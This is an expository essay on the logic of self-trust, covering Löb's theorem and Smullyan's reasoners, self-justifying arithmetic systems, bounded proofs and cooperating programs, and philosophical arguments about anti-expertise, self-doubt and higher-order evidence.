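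PA itself avoids both extremes. If it is sound, it proves neither that it is consistent nor that it is inconsistent.

### Smullyan's reasoners

Löb's proof does not require □ to mean "provable". In an exercise in Schwarz's chapter, □A means only "A is a sentence". This reading also satisfies the derivability conditions, but it reduces Gödel's theorem to the uninteresting fact that a consistent system cannot prove that 0=1 is not a sentence. The theorem becomes interesting again when □A means "the reasoner believes A". Smullyan worked out this reading in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), and *Forever Undecided* presents it as a series of puzzles.

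Smullyan ranked reasoners by how much they know about their own thinking. Here B p covers what the reasoner comes to believe later as well as what she believes now. A reasoner of type 4, the most self-aware in the ranking, meets these conditions:

- She believes every truth of propositional logic, and if she believes p and believes that p implies q, she believes q.
- She believes that she reasons in this way: for any p and q, she believes "if I believe p, and believe that p implies q, then I will believe q".
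- If she believes p, she believes B p.
- She believes that she has this kind of self-knowledge: for any p, she believes "if I ever believe p, I will believe that I believe it".

Apart from the first condition, these are the derivability conditions applied to belief. No person could meet them all, because there are infinitely many truths of logic. Smullyan remarked that the reasoner would need something like immortality.

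Such a reasoner visits an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. She believes these rules. An islander tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." She also believes that she is consistent and always will be.

She reasons as follows. "Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me, that I do not believe he is a knight. But I will also know that I do believe he is a knight, so my beliefs will contradict one another. That will never happen, since I am consistent. So I will never believe that he is a knight. That is what he said, so he told the truth, and he is a knight."

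She now believes that he is a knight, and she knows that she believes it. The islander said that she would never believe this, so she concludes that his statement was false and that he is a knave. Her belief in her own consistency has led her to believe both that he is a knight and that he is not, which makes her inconsistent.

The islander's remark plays the same role as Gödel's sentence. Given the rules of the island, "he is a knight" is true exactly when the visitor never believes it. The visitor can easily escape this by no longer believing the rules. A system such as PA does not have this option, because the corresponding equivalence for its Gödel sentence follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

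A reasoner who knows propositional logic but little about her own beliefs can believe herself consistent without harm, but believing that she is always right still leads her into error. She reasons that if the islander were a knave, she would come to believe that he is a knight, and since she is never wrong, he would be one. She concludes that he is a knight. This makes his prediction that she would never believe it false, so he is a knave. Smullyan calls such a reasoner conceited. She ends up with a false belief, though her beliefs need not contradict each other. In more self-aware reasoners, a more modest kind of self-confidence is enough to do harm, and the harm is worse.

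Löb's theorem has a counterpart on the same island. Suppose an islander says, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, it will snow tomorrow." Suppose also that the visitor trusts her own judgement about snow, meaning she believes that if she ever believes it will snow tomorrow, it will. By the steps of Löb's proof, this trust leads her to conclude that it will snow, without any evidence about the weather. Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she trusts herself about p only when she already believes p. A consistent reasoner of type 4 who accepts self-referential sentences of this kind for every p has to be modest.

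Believing oneself inconsistent is safer than believing oneself consistent, as PA\* illustrates. Smullyan noted that a reasoner who believes she is inconsistent can still be consistent, although she must have at least one false belief.

### Whether the reasoner has to be a machine

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that the mind is not a machine, because a person can see that the Gödel sentence of any machine proposed as a model of the mind is true. If he were right, these results might not apply to people. Schwarz (2025), in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, objects that Lucas's argument assumes that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical beliefs.

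Schwarz considers the set of everything PA can deduce from a person's mathematical beliefs. This avoids Smullyan's assumption that she has already drawn every conclusion from her beliefs. If a machine can list her beliefs, "deducible from my beliefs" satisfies the derivability conditions. Löb's and Gödel's theorems then apply, so if the set is consistent, it cannot contain the statement that it is consistent.

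Schwarz then drops the assumption about the machine, which the argument needs only to establish introspection, the condition that if C follows from her beliefs, then "C follows from my beliefs" does too. A person's self-knowledge can establish this instead. Suppose that whenever she believes A, she also believes that she believes A. If C follows from her beliefs A and B, she also believes that she believes A and that she believes B. PA can prove that C follows from A and B, so "C follows from my beliefs" also follows from her beliefs. To complete the argument, she must also believe the general principle that she has this self-knowledge, as Smullyan's type 4 reasoner does.

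In April 2026 a reader named Alexander found a gap in the argument. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0=0 can consistently believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent, because this second belief is not a statement of arithmetic. To turn it into one, she would have to describe all her beliefs by their code numbers. If she did this by listing the numbers in a formula, the formula's own code would be larger than any of them, so the formula could not be one of the beliefs on the list. Schwarz accepted the gap but still suspects a real paradox. The result about what follows from her beliefs still holds, but the stronger claim that nobody can consistently believe in her own consistency has no proof yet.

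### Giving up an axiom of belief

Logicians usually model belief with a set of axioms called KD45. K is the distribution condition. Under D, the reasoner never believes a contradiction. Axioms 4 and 5 require perfect self-knowledge, both of the beliefs she has (axiom 4, positive introspection) and of those she lacks (axiom 5, negative introspection). She also believes everything that the logic proves.

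Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the KD45 model of belief fails for a reasoner who can think about self-referential sentences. The logic proves that she is consistent, so she believes that she is. Axiom 4 then makes Löb's theorem apply to her beliefs, which implies that she believes a contradiction. Excluding self-referential sentences would avoid this, but people understand such sentences, and game theorists use something similar when they define common knowledge as "p, and everybody knows this very statement".

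Ahrenbach keeps the axiom of consistency and drops axiom 4. The reasoner can then hold a belief without believing that she holds it, which stops Löb's proof at line 6 and lets her safely believe that she is consistent. Ahrenbach must also drop axiom 5, because together with the other axioms it would imply axiom 4. Under one of those other axioms, she believes p only if her knowing p is compatible with her beliefs. She can therefore never believe p while believing that she does not know p, which rules out one form of distrust towards a particular belief.

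The repair is less successful for knowledge. Ahrenbach's logics keep the rules that whatever a reasoner knows is true and that she knows everything the logic proves. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "she does not know K". If she knew K, it would be true, and she would not know it. So she does not know K. This proves K, so she does know it, which is a contradiction. Schwarz discusses this argument, called the knower paradox. It does not use introspection, so giving up axiom 4 does not block it. A logic that allows such sentences about knowledge needs a further restriction. The same derivation does not work for belief, because a belief can be false.

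Under the repair for belief, Ahrenbach's reasoner can trust her own consistency only because she may be unaware of some of her beliefs. The claim that a consistent reasoner cannot condemn all its reasoning, however, applies to reasoners who know what they believe.

### Stronger systems that vouch for weaker ones

Someone who wants to keep the usual account of belief or proof can look for support in a stronger system. If we add to PA the axiom "PA is consistent", the new system proves PA's consistency but not its own. We can then add an axiom that the new system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, we can combine all the systems so far into one and start again. Schwarz's chapter describes how this sequence continues until the combined axioms are too complex to describe mechanically in arithmetic.

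Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and showed that, for any true statement that all numbers pass some mechanical test, there is a sequence that proves it just after the first infinite stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman obtained every truth of arithmetic by adding a form of the soundness schema at each step instead of only a statement of consistency. Neither result provides a method for discovering truths. There are many ways to describe an infinite stage, and a mathematician would already have to know that the statement is true to choose one that leads to its proof.

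Each step also depends on trusting that the system so far is sound, not merely consistent. PA\* is consistent, but adding the axiom "PA\* is consistent" produces a contradiction, because PA\* proves that it is inconsistent. A person who trusts PA has good reason to keep extending it. A proof in the stronger system gives no reassurance to someone who doubts PA, since it relies on everything she doubts plus one more axiom. Systems in this sequence can establish the consistency only of weaker systems, which is awkward for an artificial agent that wants to build a successor at least as capable as itself.

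### Weak systems that prove their own consistency

In papers up to *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020), the logician Dan Willard studied how much arithmetic a system can contain and still prove its own consistency. Some of his systems are weak enough to escape Gödel's theorem. They can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. They can describe proofs well enough to express their own consistency, but without multiplication they cannot construct the self-referential sentence that Gödel's argument needs.

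Willard's systems can prove their own consistency because it is one of their axioms. To show that this axiom does not make the systems inconsistent, he relied on ordinary arithmetic, which is stronger than they are. The systems also use a restricted notion of proof, in which a reasoner cannot freely use earlier results in later steps. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, concludes that Gödel's theorem "imposes sharp limits on how strong self-justifying systems may become".

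Willard's systems show that a consistent reasoner can endorse its own consistency without contradiction, provided it cannot do enough arithmetic to construct Gödel's sentence. The endorsement is not evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent system could contain the same axiom. The systems can still multiply particular numbers, so the restriction does not make them useless for arithmetic, but they cannot prove that multiplication always has a result.

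### Limits on the length of proofs

For any fixed *n*, a system such as PA can prove that no string of at most *n* symbols is a proof of a contradiction, because there are only finitely many such strings and it can check them all. Real reasoners have limited time and memory, so this partly frees them from worrying about proofs of unlimited length.

The proof needed for this check may be long. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that the shortest such proof has at least about *n*^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. If ε were ½, for example, a system would need a proof of at least about a million symbols to vouch for all its proofs of up to a trillion symbols. It remains open whether a proof of about *n* symbols is enough for the system they study.

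They also show that when a search for a short proof fails, a reasoner cannot always prove the failure within the same length limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that it will print "no". It prints "yes" if it finds one and "no" otherwise. Since the system proves only truths, the search fails and the program prints "no". The search would have found any proof of this with at most *k* symbols, so any such proof must be longer.

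Löb's theorem also has a version for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a statement p(*k*) about a number *k*, and a limit f(*k*) on proof length that grows fast enough with *k*. If the system proves, for all *k* at once, that p(*k*) is true whenever p(*k*) has a proof within the limit, then it proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. So a system can prove case by case that its short proofs are reliable, but if it proves this as a general rule for p(*k*), it also proves p(*k*) for all large *k*.

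Critch illustrates this with a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The players are programs that can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that the other will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and betrays if it doesn't. When two copies of this program play each other, both find a proof and cooperate, provided *k* is large enough. One would expect both searches to fail, because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

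For large *k*, the two copies cooperate. Let p(*k*) be the statement that they do. If there is a short enough proof of p(*k*), both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(*k*) true. The system can prove this for all *k* by examining the code, and the bounded theorem then implies p(*k*) for large *k*. Trusting the proof is justified because the programs cooperate when they find it.

Critch's proof assumed that a system can verify a proof with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to the original's. Duclaux and colleagues removed this assumption for a specific extension of PA, where they needed only that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the original's length. They checked the theorem, and the cooperation that follows from it, in the proof-checking language Lean.

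## Sorensen, Egan and Elga, 1988 to 2005: why a coherent believer cannot think itself mostly wrong

Löb's theorem limits how far a consistent reasoner can vouch for itself. Another argument, which needs no arithmetic, limits how far such a reasoner can consider itself wrong. It starts from a remark that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942: "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did."

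The remark sounds absurd, but both halves can be true at once, because people forget outings. Sorensen's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists several ways to express the same thought without absurdity. A friend can say that Moore went to the pictures and doesn't believe it. Moore himself can say that he went but did not believe it at the time, or that if he went and doesn't believe it, his memory must be failing. The remark is absurd only when a person asserts both halves about herself in the present.

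Suppose a woman knows what she believes, and she believes "p, but I do not believe p". She then believes p, so she also believes that she believes p, which contradicts the second half of her thought. If she instead believes "p, but I believe not-p", she believes p and, since she is right about her beliefs, also believes not-p. So a consistent reasoner with self-knowledge cannot believe either version, although either could be true of her.

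Sorensen calls such a proposition a blindspot. His example is "polar bears have black skin, but I believe they do not". A colleague may have excellent evidence that a zoologist is making this mistake. If he shows her the evidence and it convinces her that the skin is black, she stops making the mistake and can say only that she had been wrong.

### Sorensen's proof

Sorensen applied the same reasoning to a more general kind of self-criticism. He defined an anti-expert about p as someone who believes p when p is false, or does not believe p when p is true. The table shows what happens when a reasoner believes she is an anti-expert about p.

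| Her attitude to p | What she believes about her attitude | What her anti-expertise then implies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes p | "I believe p" | p is false | This contradicts her belief in p |
| She believes not-p | "I do not believe p" | p is true | This contradicts her belief in not-p |
| She suspends judgement | "I do not believe p" | p is true | She has to start believing p |

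The entries in the second column follow from self-knowledge, and consistency then rules out the first two rows. The third row contains no contradiction, since "I do not believe p" and "I am an anti-expert about p" can both be true. But together they imply p, so a reasoner who believes whatever follows from her beliefs will come to believe p, which puts her in the first row. The proof needs this requirement, which logicians call closure under logic, only for the reasoner who suspends judgement.

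Sorensen's definition counts some people with good judgement as anti-experts. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain may not believe outright that it will rain. If it does rain, she counts as an anti-expert about rain, though she was only being cautious. Raleigh points out in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* (2021) that other philosophers use the word more narrowly. On the narrower definition, p is false if an anti-expert about p believes it and true if she disbelieves it, and nothing follows if she has no opinion. A consistent reasoner can accept that she is an anti-expert in this sense. For example, a man may know that he is wrong whenever he feels sure which way to turn outside a station. He can avoid forming an opinion and ask for directions.

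### How many mistakes a coherent reasoner can expect

When a reasoner has credences instead of outright beliefs, even a modest suspicion that she is wrong can make her inconsistent. Suppose her credence in q is above 0.99, and her credence that she is badly wrong about q is above 0.05. Being badly wrong means being more than 99% confident of q when it is false, or less than 1% confident of q when it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt shows that these credences are inconsistent. She knows that her credence in q is above 0.99, so she can rule out the second way of being badly wrong. Her credence that q is false must then be above 0.05, which puts her credence in q below 0.95 and contradicts the assumption that it is above 0.99.

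Being slightly unsure of her own credences would make little difference. Her credence that she is badly wrong can be no higher than her credence in not-q, which is below 0.01, plus her credence that she is less than 1% confident of q. For her credence that she is badly wrong to exceed 0.05, she would have to think there was more than a 4% chance that her confidence in q is below 1%, when it is actually above 99%.

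People who doubt themselves usually doubt their judgment about a whole subject rather than one claim. Suppose a coherent reasoner has credence 0.9 in each of 100 claims about geology, and knows it. She has credence 0.1 that any given claim is false, so she should expect 100 × 0.1 = 10 errors. This is true whether or not the errors are independent, because expected values add. She cannot expect 50 errors unless her credences average 0.5.

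She can still give some credence to many of the claims being false. She might think there is a 20% chance that her textbook was a hoax in which half the claims were invented, and an 80% chance that it contains no errors. Then each claim has a 10% chance of being false, as required. But her credence that at least 50 claims are false can't exceed 20%, because 0.2 × 50 already accounts for all ten expected errors. If she thinks the errors are independent, that credence must be below 1 in 10²³.

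Egan and Elga proved their bounds using a more sensitive measure of error. According to Christensen's *Epistemic Self-Respect* (2007), they assumed that a rational person has coherent credences and is certain what they are, and they stipulated that her beliefs about her own credences are reasonably accurate. They measured the accuracy of her credences with the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade weather forecasts. The penalty for each claim is the square of the difference between her credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Certainty of the right answer scores 0, certainty of the wrong answer scores 1, and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

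A short calculation shows why this measure limits self-criticism. A reasoner with credence *c* in a claim expects a penalty of

*c*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *c*)*c*² = *c*(1 − *c*)

which is never more than 0.25. A coherent reasoner who knows her credences therefore cannot expect to do worse than somebody who answers 0.5 to every question. The geologist with credence 0.9 in each claim expects an average penalty of 0.09. If half her claims were false, it would be 0.41. Egan and Elga concluded, in a passage Christensen quotes, that "It is never rational to count oneself as an anti-expert". Anyone who does so must either be incoherent or have poor access to her own beliefs.

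Whether a coherent believer can think itself mostly wrong depends on how confident it must be in something to count as believing it. Suppose a host has invited three friends. There is a 40% chance that the trains will run and all three will come. Otherwise a neighbour will drive just one of them, chosen at random. The host's credence that any particular friend will come is 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.6, but her credence that two of them will stay away is also 0.6. If a credence above one half were enough for belief, she would believe of each friend that he will come, and also believe that most of these beliefs are false.

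Her credences are coherent, and she expects only 1.2 of the three beliefs to be false, which is fewer than half. But the case shows that the result depends on how confident someone has to be to count as believing. If belief requires a credence of at least *t*, her credence that half or more of her beliefs are false is at most 2(1 − *t*). When *t* is above ⅔, this limit is lower than *t*, so she cannot believe that half or more of them are false, but with a threshold below ⅔ she sometimes can.

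### Responding to news of a bad track record

If a person learns that one of her faculties is unreliable, Egan and Elga recommend that she hold the beliefs it gave her less firmly and be readier to give them up. How much less firmly depends on how unreliable the faculty is and how good her other sources are. If she learns that it is anti-reliable, they recommend that she suspend judgement. She could reverse the readings of a compass that points south, but she cannot do the same with her own considered opinion on a subject, because the reversed opinion would become her considered opinion and the evidence of anti-reliability would apply to it too.

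The entry on self-doubt discusses their example of a teacher whose memory is getting worse. He believes a student is called Sarah, then overhears somebody call her Kate. Suppose this is 20 times as likely if her name is not Sarah. If his credence that she is Sarah started at 0.99, it should now be 0.83. If he had already lowered it to 0.90 because of his failing memory, it should now be 0.31. Taking the decline into account makes his belief much easier to overturn.

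As the entry points out, this calculation skips the interesting step, because it does not explain why news about his memory should have lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.90. Another of Egan and Elga's examples has the same difficulty. Professor X, a geologist, studies the record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z is an anti-expert about geology. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say that she should change her opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert, because her past errors are evidence that her present views are mistaken. The entry replies that she has no reason to revise her present views if she attributes anti-expertise only to her past self, and that she is incoherent if she attributes it to her present self.

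This dilemma is less serious than it looks, because she can change her opinion without first believing that it is wrong. Before seeing the record, she may think that a claim about glaciers is 90% likely to be true, but also hold the conditional opinion that it is only 50% likely if the person whose judgement she is relying on has a terrible record. When she learns that she is that person, her credence becomes 50%. She never holds the claim at 90% while thinking that 90% is too high. The objection does show that consistency and coherence leave open how far her confidence ought to fall.

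### From one subject to every belief

The calculation for the 100 geological claims also applies to everything that a person now believes because of her eyesight. If her credences in these beliefs average 0.9, she has to expect that her eyesight has misled her about one in ten of them. An optician may convince her that the true figure is one in two. She can accept this, but her credences then have to fall until they average 0.5, and she will no longer believe much of what she seems to see. She can distrust her eyesight in this way because she learned about its faults by some other means.

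Now let the list contain everything a unified reasoner believes. Its belief-forming mechanisms produced every item, so the proportion of false items is also the proportion of its present beliefs that those mechanisms got wrong. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.9, the reasoner must expect this proportion to be at most a tenth. Its opinion of its mechanisms comes from the same mechanisms and is itself on the list. If it comes to think that the list is mostly false, its credences must fall, and most of the items will no longer be beliefs.

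The limit applies to any group of beliefs that the reasoner can list claim by claim, including its beliefs about politics or its own abilities. The reasoner therefore cannot suppose that its important beliefs are mostly false and rely on its many trivial beliefs, such as that the floor is solid, to make most of its beliefs true overall.

The limit still allows a low opinion of the mechanisms in other respects. A chemist can believe that most of her ideas are wrong, because she tests them and believes only the few that pass. A historian of science can believe that most theories scientists once accepted were false, but to stay confident in today's theories, she must think they differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

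Guesses are also exempt. A detective with ten suspects may have credence 0.2 that the butler did it and a lower credence for each of the others. If all her cases are like this, she should expect her leading suspect to be innocent four times out of five. She can accept that her best guesses are mostly wrong, because she does not believe them.

### The errors an author can admit

Raymond Wilder apologised for the errors in his 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, and a reprint thirty years later contained three pages of corrections. In 1965 the logician D. C. Makinson based the preface paradox on this apology. If a rational person who believes p and q separately must also believe "p and q", then Wilder, who believed each statement in his book, should have believed that it had no mistakes.

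Wilder could not have believed "my statement on page 40 is false, but I believe it", since that would have been a blindspot for him. Sorensen observes in his encyclopedia entry that "there is a mistake somewhere in this book" is equivalent to a long list of such blindspots joined by "or". A person can often believe that at least one item on such a list is true without being able to believe any particular item. For example, she can believe that either the number of stars is even and she does not believe it, or the number is odd and she does not believe that.

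Admitting that the book contains an error somewhere is also much weaker than believing that it is mostly wrong. The author with credence 0.99 in each of her 300 sentences expects only three errors. She can be confident that there is at least one, but her credence that at least half the sentences are false can be at most 0.02.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg accepted that an author's beliefs can be inconsistent and still rational. He gave up the principle that someone who believes two claims must also believe their conjunction. Sorensen replies that if inconsistent beliefs were acceptable, it would be hard to see why anyone should try to solve a paradox, since a paradox is a small set of plausible claims that cannot all be true. Kyburg could answer that an inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread over hundreds of beliefs but not when it involves only four.

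Admitting errors is harder in a subject such as logic. Sorensen imagines a student who has to pick out 100 truths from a list of logical truths and contradictions. She believes each of her answers, but she also modestly believes that at least one of them is wrong. If one is wrong, she believes a contradiction. If none is wrong, all her answers are logical truths, so her modest belief is itself a contradiction. An author can use credences to admit coherently to mistakes about history, but the student cannot do the same for logic, because a coherent reasoner has credence 1 in every logical truth.

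### Giving up the assumptions one at a time

A reasoner who gives up consistency can believe anything about herself, but how much error she can admit depends on whether her credences stay coherent. If only her outright beliefs are inconsistent, she can admit to errors as an author does in a preface. To believe a large set of claims firmly while expecting half of them to be false, she needs incoherent credences as well, and these would lead her to make bets on which she expects to lose money. With credence 0.9 in each of 100 claims, she would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given claim is true. All 100 tickets would cost her $90, but if she expects 50 of the claims to be false, she expects to get only $50 back.

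A reasoner can distrust her own beliefs when she does not recognise them as hers. Suppose a woman is about to take a quiz, and someone who has studied people like her says that most of her answers will be wrong. She can believe him because she does not yet know which of her beliefs the quiz is about. Once she reads the questions and notices what she is inclined to answer, she has to either become less sure of those answers or doubt the prediction.

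Christensen argues that Egan and Elga required too much self-knowledge, because they assumed that a rational person is certain what her credences are. People can be mistaken about their own credences, and even a perfectly rational person would need some reason to think that she was an exception. Her evidence could hardly justify complete certainty about what her credences are.

Christensen gives an example of how someone slightly uncertain about his own credences can coherently disapprove of one he might have. Suppose psychologists tell him that, like many people, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah, without realising it. He may give their finding some weight. But far more people believe to some degree that they are the Messiah than actually are, so even supposing that the psychologists are right about him, he thinks the chance that he is the Messiah is less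 than one in a million. He can coherently think this as long as he considers it unlikely that he really has the credence they describe.

He cannot do the same with a credence that he is fairly sure he has. In another of his examples, he has credence 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny, and he is 90% sure that this is his credence. He also suspects himself of optimism, and thinks that if his credence is 0.8, the chance of sun is only 0.6. The rules of probability then require his credence in sun to be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, depending on what he thinks the chance of sun is if his credence is something else. His credence is in fact 0.8, so he is incoherent. Egan and Elga's limit therefore loosens gradually as a reasoner becomes less certain of its own credences.

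Christensen argues that this limit does not depend on anything special about the first-person point of view. Suppose his credences about the weather happen to be close to his wife's, and he knows what hers are. If he thinks she is much too optimistic, he is incoherent in the same way as before, even if he has not noticed that he agrees with her. Because a patient does not share her doctor's opinions, she can coherently think the doctor is mostly wrong. If she shared them and knew what they were, she could no more coherently think this of the doctor than of herself.

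If a mind is not unified, one part can treat another as the patient treats the doctor. Egan's student, for example, rejects induction in class but relies on it at the billiard table. The limit still applies to each part separately, so a part that thinks another is mostly wrong cannot think the same of itself.

The remaining assumption is that the reasoner's beliefs are closed under logic, meaning that she believes everything that follows from them. Without this assumption, she can suspend judgement about p while believing that she is an anti-expert about p. She sees that p follows from her beliefs but declines to believe it. Conee recommended this response for a case where the evidence of anti-expertise seems impossible to reject.

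### A device that makes every answer wrong

Christensen (2010) presents a version of Conee's case in *Higher-Order Evidence*. A neurologist knows of a device that makes its wearer believe that her brain is in state S when it is not, and not believe this when it is. The neurologist has watched many trials and is extremely confident that the device works. She is also confident that her own brain is not in state S. Then somebody puts the device on her head and switches it on.

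She does not believe that her brain is in state S, so if the device works, her brain is in state S. If she draws this conclusion, she believes that her brain is in state S, so it is not. None of her options is stable. According to Raleigh, Conee advised her to suspend judgement without going on to conclude that her brain is in state S.

Sorensen objected to this advice because a theory that lets someone ignore such an obvious consequence of what she knows sets a low standard for rationality. He also argued that an attentive, perfectly rational person who believes both "if p then q" and "p" cannot choose whether to believe q, because in grasping the premises she already accepts the conclusion. This second objection will not persuade philosophers who reject closure on other grounds.

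Sorensen himself thought she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however many trials she has seen. He compared this belief to "I do not exist", which no amount of evidence could make rational. It would always be more reasonable to suspect that somebody had rigged the trials. But he thought she could become more confident that the device works, and could believe that it might.

We can use credences to work out how far she can trust the device. Suppose she believes something when her credence in it is above 0.9, and she is certain that her brain is not in state S if the device fails. Suppose also that her credence that the device works is 0.8. If she does not believe that her brain is in state S, her credence that it is should also be 0.8. This position is stable, because 0.8 is too low to count as belief. She thinks it quite likely that she is failing to believe a truth,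 as a cautious person often does. If her credence in the device is 0.95, she has no stable position. Without the belief that her brain is in state S, her credence that it is should be 0.95, which counts as believing it. But once she believes it, the device has probably made the belief false. On these assumptions, Sorensen's advice amounts to keeping her credence in the device at or below 0.9, even if the trials would justify a colleague in being almost certain that it works.

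Choices can be unstable in the same way. Sorensen discusses an example from Brian Skyrms in which a psychologist who predicts people's choices with 90% accuracy offers someone a red box and a blue box. He has put $1 in the box he expects her to choose and $10 in the other. Once she decides on one box, she has a reason to prefer the other. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey thought that someone who seems to be in this position should re-examine her beliefs and desires before choosing. Sorensen gives the neurologist similar advice.

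Raleigh describes a case with no evidence to refuse. Let M be the total mental state that a woman would be in if she kept all her present thoughts and added one more belief, "I am not in M". If she does not form this belief, she is not in M, and the claim is true. If she does form it, she is in M, and the claim is false. She can work this out by reflection alone. Thinking about something else first would not help, because the same problem would arise for her new state.

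The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave a simpler example of the same instability, the sentence "You do not believe this sentence." Some philosophers doubt that a sentence that refers to itself in this way makes a definite claim that anyone could believe. Raleigh thinks the new case avoids this doubt, since whether a person is in a certain mental state is a plain fact.

If Raleigh is right, refusing the evidence cannot be a complete answer to cases of anti-expertise. On his view, a reasoner who reflects on M must accept that she is an anti-expert about one proposition, and Sorensen proved that nobody can accept this while satisfying all his assumptions. So no reasoner who can think about M satisfies those assumptions for every proposition. Gödel's theorem led to a similar restriction on self-knowledge. However, the exceptions to Sorensen's assumptions all concern propositions whose truth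 depends on whether the reasoner believes them. The truth of her beliefs about geology does not depend on whether she holds them, so the limit on how many errors she can expect among them still applies.

### Evidence too strong to ignore

Another objection is that a person should sometimes believe they are an anti-expert even though the belief is incoherent. The encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt mentions several philosophers, including Conee and Christensen, who have discussed evidence of incompetence so overwhelming that it might seem to require this belief.

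Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* contains a case in which following the evidence leads to incoherence. A man volunteers to take a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. About 80% of people are susceptible, and they almost always get the answers wrong but feel normal and very confident. While he drinks a coffee beforehand, the experimenters give him a practice question with the premises that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He is certain it follows that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him the drug was in the coffee.

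Christensen thinks the reasoner's confidence in his answer should drop dramatically, and most people would agree. But the answer was correct and a matter of pure logic, so coherence requires him to stay certain of it. The case counts against coherence as a complete account of how people should treat evidence about themselves. It does not show that he can doubt his answer and stay coherent, which Egan and Elga's result rules out. He can become unsure of his answer without believing both that it is right and that he is probably wrong.

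Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disputes Egan and Elga's conclusion more directly, describing cases in which real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. The argument is about "agents like us", who are not perfectly coherent and cannot always drop a belief when they have reason to. For example, a man might become convinced, whenever his wife is late, that she has had an accident. He has been wrong every time, but the conviction keeps returning. If he admits that his beliefs on this subject are mostly false, he can stop himself from calling the hospitals.

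Egan and Elga can reply that he would be better off without the conviction, and that while he has it, he is either incoherent or divided against himself. Both points seem right, but neither gives him a reason to stop admitting that he is an anti-expert about his wife's safety. A person who cannot meet an ideal does not always do best by imitating someone who does. If he withdrew the admission, he would still be convinced that she had had an accident, and he would have no reason to distrust that conviction.

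## How a coherent believer can respond to evidence of its own errors

Egan and Elga's result seems to rule out even reasonable self-doubt. The doctor who has been awake for 36 hours is confident in her diagnosis of embolism, and she knows how confident she is. By their argument, she cannot coherently think that the diagnosis is much less likely to be right than her confidence implies. Yet anyone who knew how long she had been awake, including the patient, would want her to have some doubt of this kind.

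Philosophers have proposed several rules that would let a believer doubt herself and stay coherent. All of these rules face the same difficulty, which is that she will rate her credences highly if she uses those same credences to judge them.

### Why self-trust comes so cheaply

David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), imagined someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of deciding from evidence how strongly to believe things. She wants the most accurate method, but she needs a method to estimate how accurate each one is, and the ranking depends on which she uses. Lewis compared her to a shopper who finds that several consumer magazines have each ranked consumer magazines.

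Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Immodesty alone is a poor reason to trust a method, because a fortune-teller can get a favourable answer about her crystal ball from the ball itself. But if a method rates a rival as more accurate, that is a good reason to distrust it, and trust in it can't be stable, because anyone who trusts it ought to switch to the rival.

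How easily a credence passes this test depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose a woman has credence 0.8 in rain and is considering what number to report. If she reports *r*, her expected penalty under the squared-error score is

0.8(1 − *r*)² + 0.2*r*² = 0.16 + (*r* − 0.8)²

which is lowest when *r* is 0.8. The table compares this with the absolute-error score, where the penalty is the plain distance between the report and the truth.

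| Number reported | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A woman with credence 0.8 in rain expects to do best under absolute error by claiming to be certain of it. Statisticians call a score proper if each person expects to score best by reporting her own credence, whatever it is. Squared error is proper. Under it, a friend with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.28 from reporting 0.8. Each woman expects her own number to score better than the other's, and coherence doesn't help decide between them.

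Requiring a method to be immodest can also favor a bad one. Lewis examined a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which estimate how common a kind of thing is by adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones. A large λ slows learning. Lewis scored the methods by their average squared error in estimating frequencies from all samples of a given size, rather than scoring one person's present credences. On this measure, exactly one value of λ is immodest, and it is 0 if everything observed so far is of one kind. Someone who has seen only one raven, a black one, would then have to be certain that the next raven will be black. Lewis kept the requirement and preferred to blame the measure of accuracy.

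Elga has argued that a complete method, one that covers every situation, can never recommend a rival over itself. Christensen (2013) quotes the argument in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*. Suppose that methods M and N prescribe different states of belief for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, and that M also requires its user to switch to N as soon as she sees lightning. If she then sees a rainbow, M requires her to be in both states at once.

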